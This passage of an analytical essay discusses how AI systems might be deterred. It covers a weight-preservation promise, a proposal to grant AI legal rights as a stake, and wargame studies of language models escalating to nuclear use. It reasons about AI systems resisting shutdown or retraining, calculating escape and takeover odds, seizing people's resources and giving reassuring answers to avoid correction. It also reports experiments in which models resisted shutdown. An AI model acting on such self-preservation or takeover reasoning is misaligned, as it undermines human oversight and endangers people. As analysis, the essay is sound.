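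A threat to "the system" may also be ambiguous. A language model consists of weights, the numbers set by training, and a company can run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once. The threat could be to end one conversation, stop every running copy, delete the weights or retrain them towards a different goal. Only the first might matter to a system whose sole goal is to finish its present task. Retraining might matter most to a system with a long-term goal, because the retrained version could work against that goal.

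Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This could matter to a system that thought someone might run it again. Suppose a system expects its developer to retire it soon and values waiting at 20, a successful escape at 100 and deletion after a failed attempt at 0. Waiting is the better choice only if an escape attempt has more than an 80% chance of failing. If the promise applies whatever the system does, it might add 30 to the value of both waiting and failing, which lowers this threshold to 71%. If the developer keeps only the weights of systems that cooperated, the promise adds 30 only to waiting, and the threshold falls to 50%.

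### Legal rights as a stake

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give AI systems much more to lose. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers an advanced system whose goals only partly match those of the company that owns it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company has a reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the system has a reason to resist. Threatening the system with legal punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. Aum's leaders similarly had little to gain by holding back once they expected the police to come whatever they did.

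Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. For example, peace might be worth 60 to each side, while a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 80 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. If both attack, each gets 20. Since 80 is more than 60 and 20 is more than 0, both sides attack.

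A right not to be shut down would not solve this, because it mostly makes the system better off at people's expense. In the example, peace gives the two sides 120 to divide, so no division gives each of them the 80 that a successful attack is worth. Salib and Goldstein add that people could not credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems became more capable.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. A system might sell a cure for cancer in return for computing power to use on its own goals. Each side gives up something it values less than what it receives, and a side that destroyed the other would lose all future trade.

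| Rules | Value of peace to people | Value of peace to the system | Who gains by attacking a peaceful opponent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rights | 60 | 60 | Both |
| Weak protection from shutdown | 45 | 75 | Both |
| Strong protection from shutdown | 35 | 85 | People |
| Trade | 100 | 100 | Neither |

Trade can make peace more attractive, but peace in this example still requires some trust. A side that expects an attack gets 20 by fighting and 0 by holding back, so each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A contract not to destroy each other would not solve this, because a side that had been destroyed could not enforce it.

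If an AI system owned property, a judge could also fine it for a small offence. A system that owns nothing and already expects to be deleted has little to fear from any penalty. Salib and Goldstein therefore see these rights as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AI systems.

The proposal does much less to deter a system with an unbounded goal. If trade lets the chess maximiser play a million games under human control instead of 950, and takeover still offers a billion, the chance of failure needed to deter it falls only from 99.9999% to 99.9%. Trade would have to be worth nearly as much as takeover, and that depends on people still having something valuable to sell.

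Salib and Goldstein think AI systems might gain more from trading with people than from attacking them, partly because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI system does everything better than people, it can gain by buying from them the things at which its advantage is smallest and spending its own time on the rest. But this shows only that trade is better than leaving people alone, while a system considering an attack would compare trade with taking people's land, energy and computers. If trade with humanity is worth 5 units a year to the system and it could get 8 from the resources that people use, it gains by taking them.

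Property could also make a system harder to stop. Suppose wealth raises the value of the status quo from 20 to 50, with success worth 100 and destruction 0. The chance of being stopped needed to deter the system then falls from 80% to 50%. Before it had wealth, the system saw an 85% chance that people would stop it, so it held back. If it then buys data centres in several countries and the chance falls to 40%, it attacks, even though it now has more to lose.

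Governments could also revoke the rights. Salib and Goldstein expect the profits from trade to give people a continuing reason to respect the rights, but governments have often seized the property of companies and minorities whose business was useful to the state. Courts would also have to decide how to divide property and debts when a system copies itself, since one copy could keep the money and leave another with the debts. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal is "not a panacea". It looks most promising for systems that want a limited amount and that people can still stop.

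### Language models in simulated crises

In experiments since 2024, some language models have resisted shutdown or changes to their goals, though their behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. Researchers have also had models play national leaders in wargames, which lets them count how often the models respond to nuclear threats.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The study ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict. The models tended to build up their armed forces, and some escalated suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat did so in at most about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4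 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm did so in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. (He is not the Keith Payne who advised planners to study each opponent's values.) GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted its next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

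Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets rather than whole cities, were used in 95% of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents turned a lesser nuclear action into a full attack.

Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included warnings as well as strikes, and after 27% of 285 conditional threats. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, but the models did return their forces to where they had been before the crisis in about 7% of their choices.

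These figures do not show that the threats had no effect. To measure their effect, one would have to know how often opponents de-escalated in similar positions without a threat. Many of the threats were also meant to make an opponent give up territory, which is harder than deterring an attack.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a scenario deadline and all of its games with one. Payne suggests that its training had made it restrained, and that deadline pressure could overcome this. The threshold formula offers a simpler explanation. When no turns remained in which to recover, holding back meant losing, so the status quo was worth very little. Before one nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in 1941, although they were deciding about their own country.

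### Why role-play is weak evidence of goals

Payne's instructions and scoring encouraged escalation. Payne told the models in one scenario that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another that defeat would mean the end of their government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game. A player who understood these rules would often escalate, whatever its goals outside the game.

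The instructions also described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When Gemini, playing the unpredictable leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it may have been acting out that description rather than using the madman theory for purposes of its own.

Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the instructions cannot fully explain their behaviour. He and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had found similar differences between earlier models across nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. This is good evidence that models have recognisable styles of play, but much weaker evidence that they have goals they would protect outside a game, since a model loses nothing when an imaginary city is destroyed. Twenty-one games are also too few to measure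 most of the differences between the three models precisely.

Models answered quite differently when they had no opponent to beat or score to improve. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in 76 crises involving nuclear-armed states. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because Payne counted a single strike in a game of many turns as nuclear use. But the large difference is a reason not to treat either result as a model's settled attitude to nuclear war.

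Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. On the escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The models may still have been fairly consistent, because a model that chose one option 85% of the time would give five matching answers about 44% of the time. A model might also switch between options that it rated almost equally. However, on 24% of the escalation questions, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An opponent that varied in this way would be hard to describe with fixed values of S, G and D.

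The recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This may be sensible, since the two countries have different forces and policies. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But if a model is working out what would suit China, its answer is weak evidence of what the model itself would risk destruction to achieve.

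In a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic said it was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic was judging its own products, and its conclusions do not cover later models or other companies' systems. If the conclusions are correct, these two models had no lasting hostile aim that a threat could deter.

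If a later system does have such an aim, asking the system about it may not reveal it. Achen and Snidal distrusted what leaders said about their own preferences. An AI system that expected its developer to retrain it for giving the wrong answer would likewise have a strong reason to give a reassuring one.
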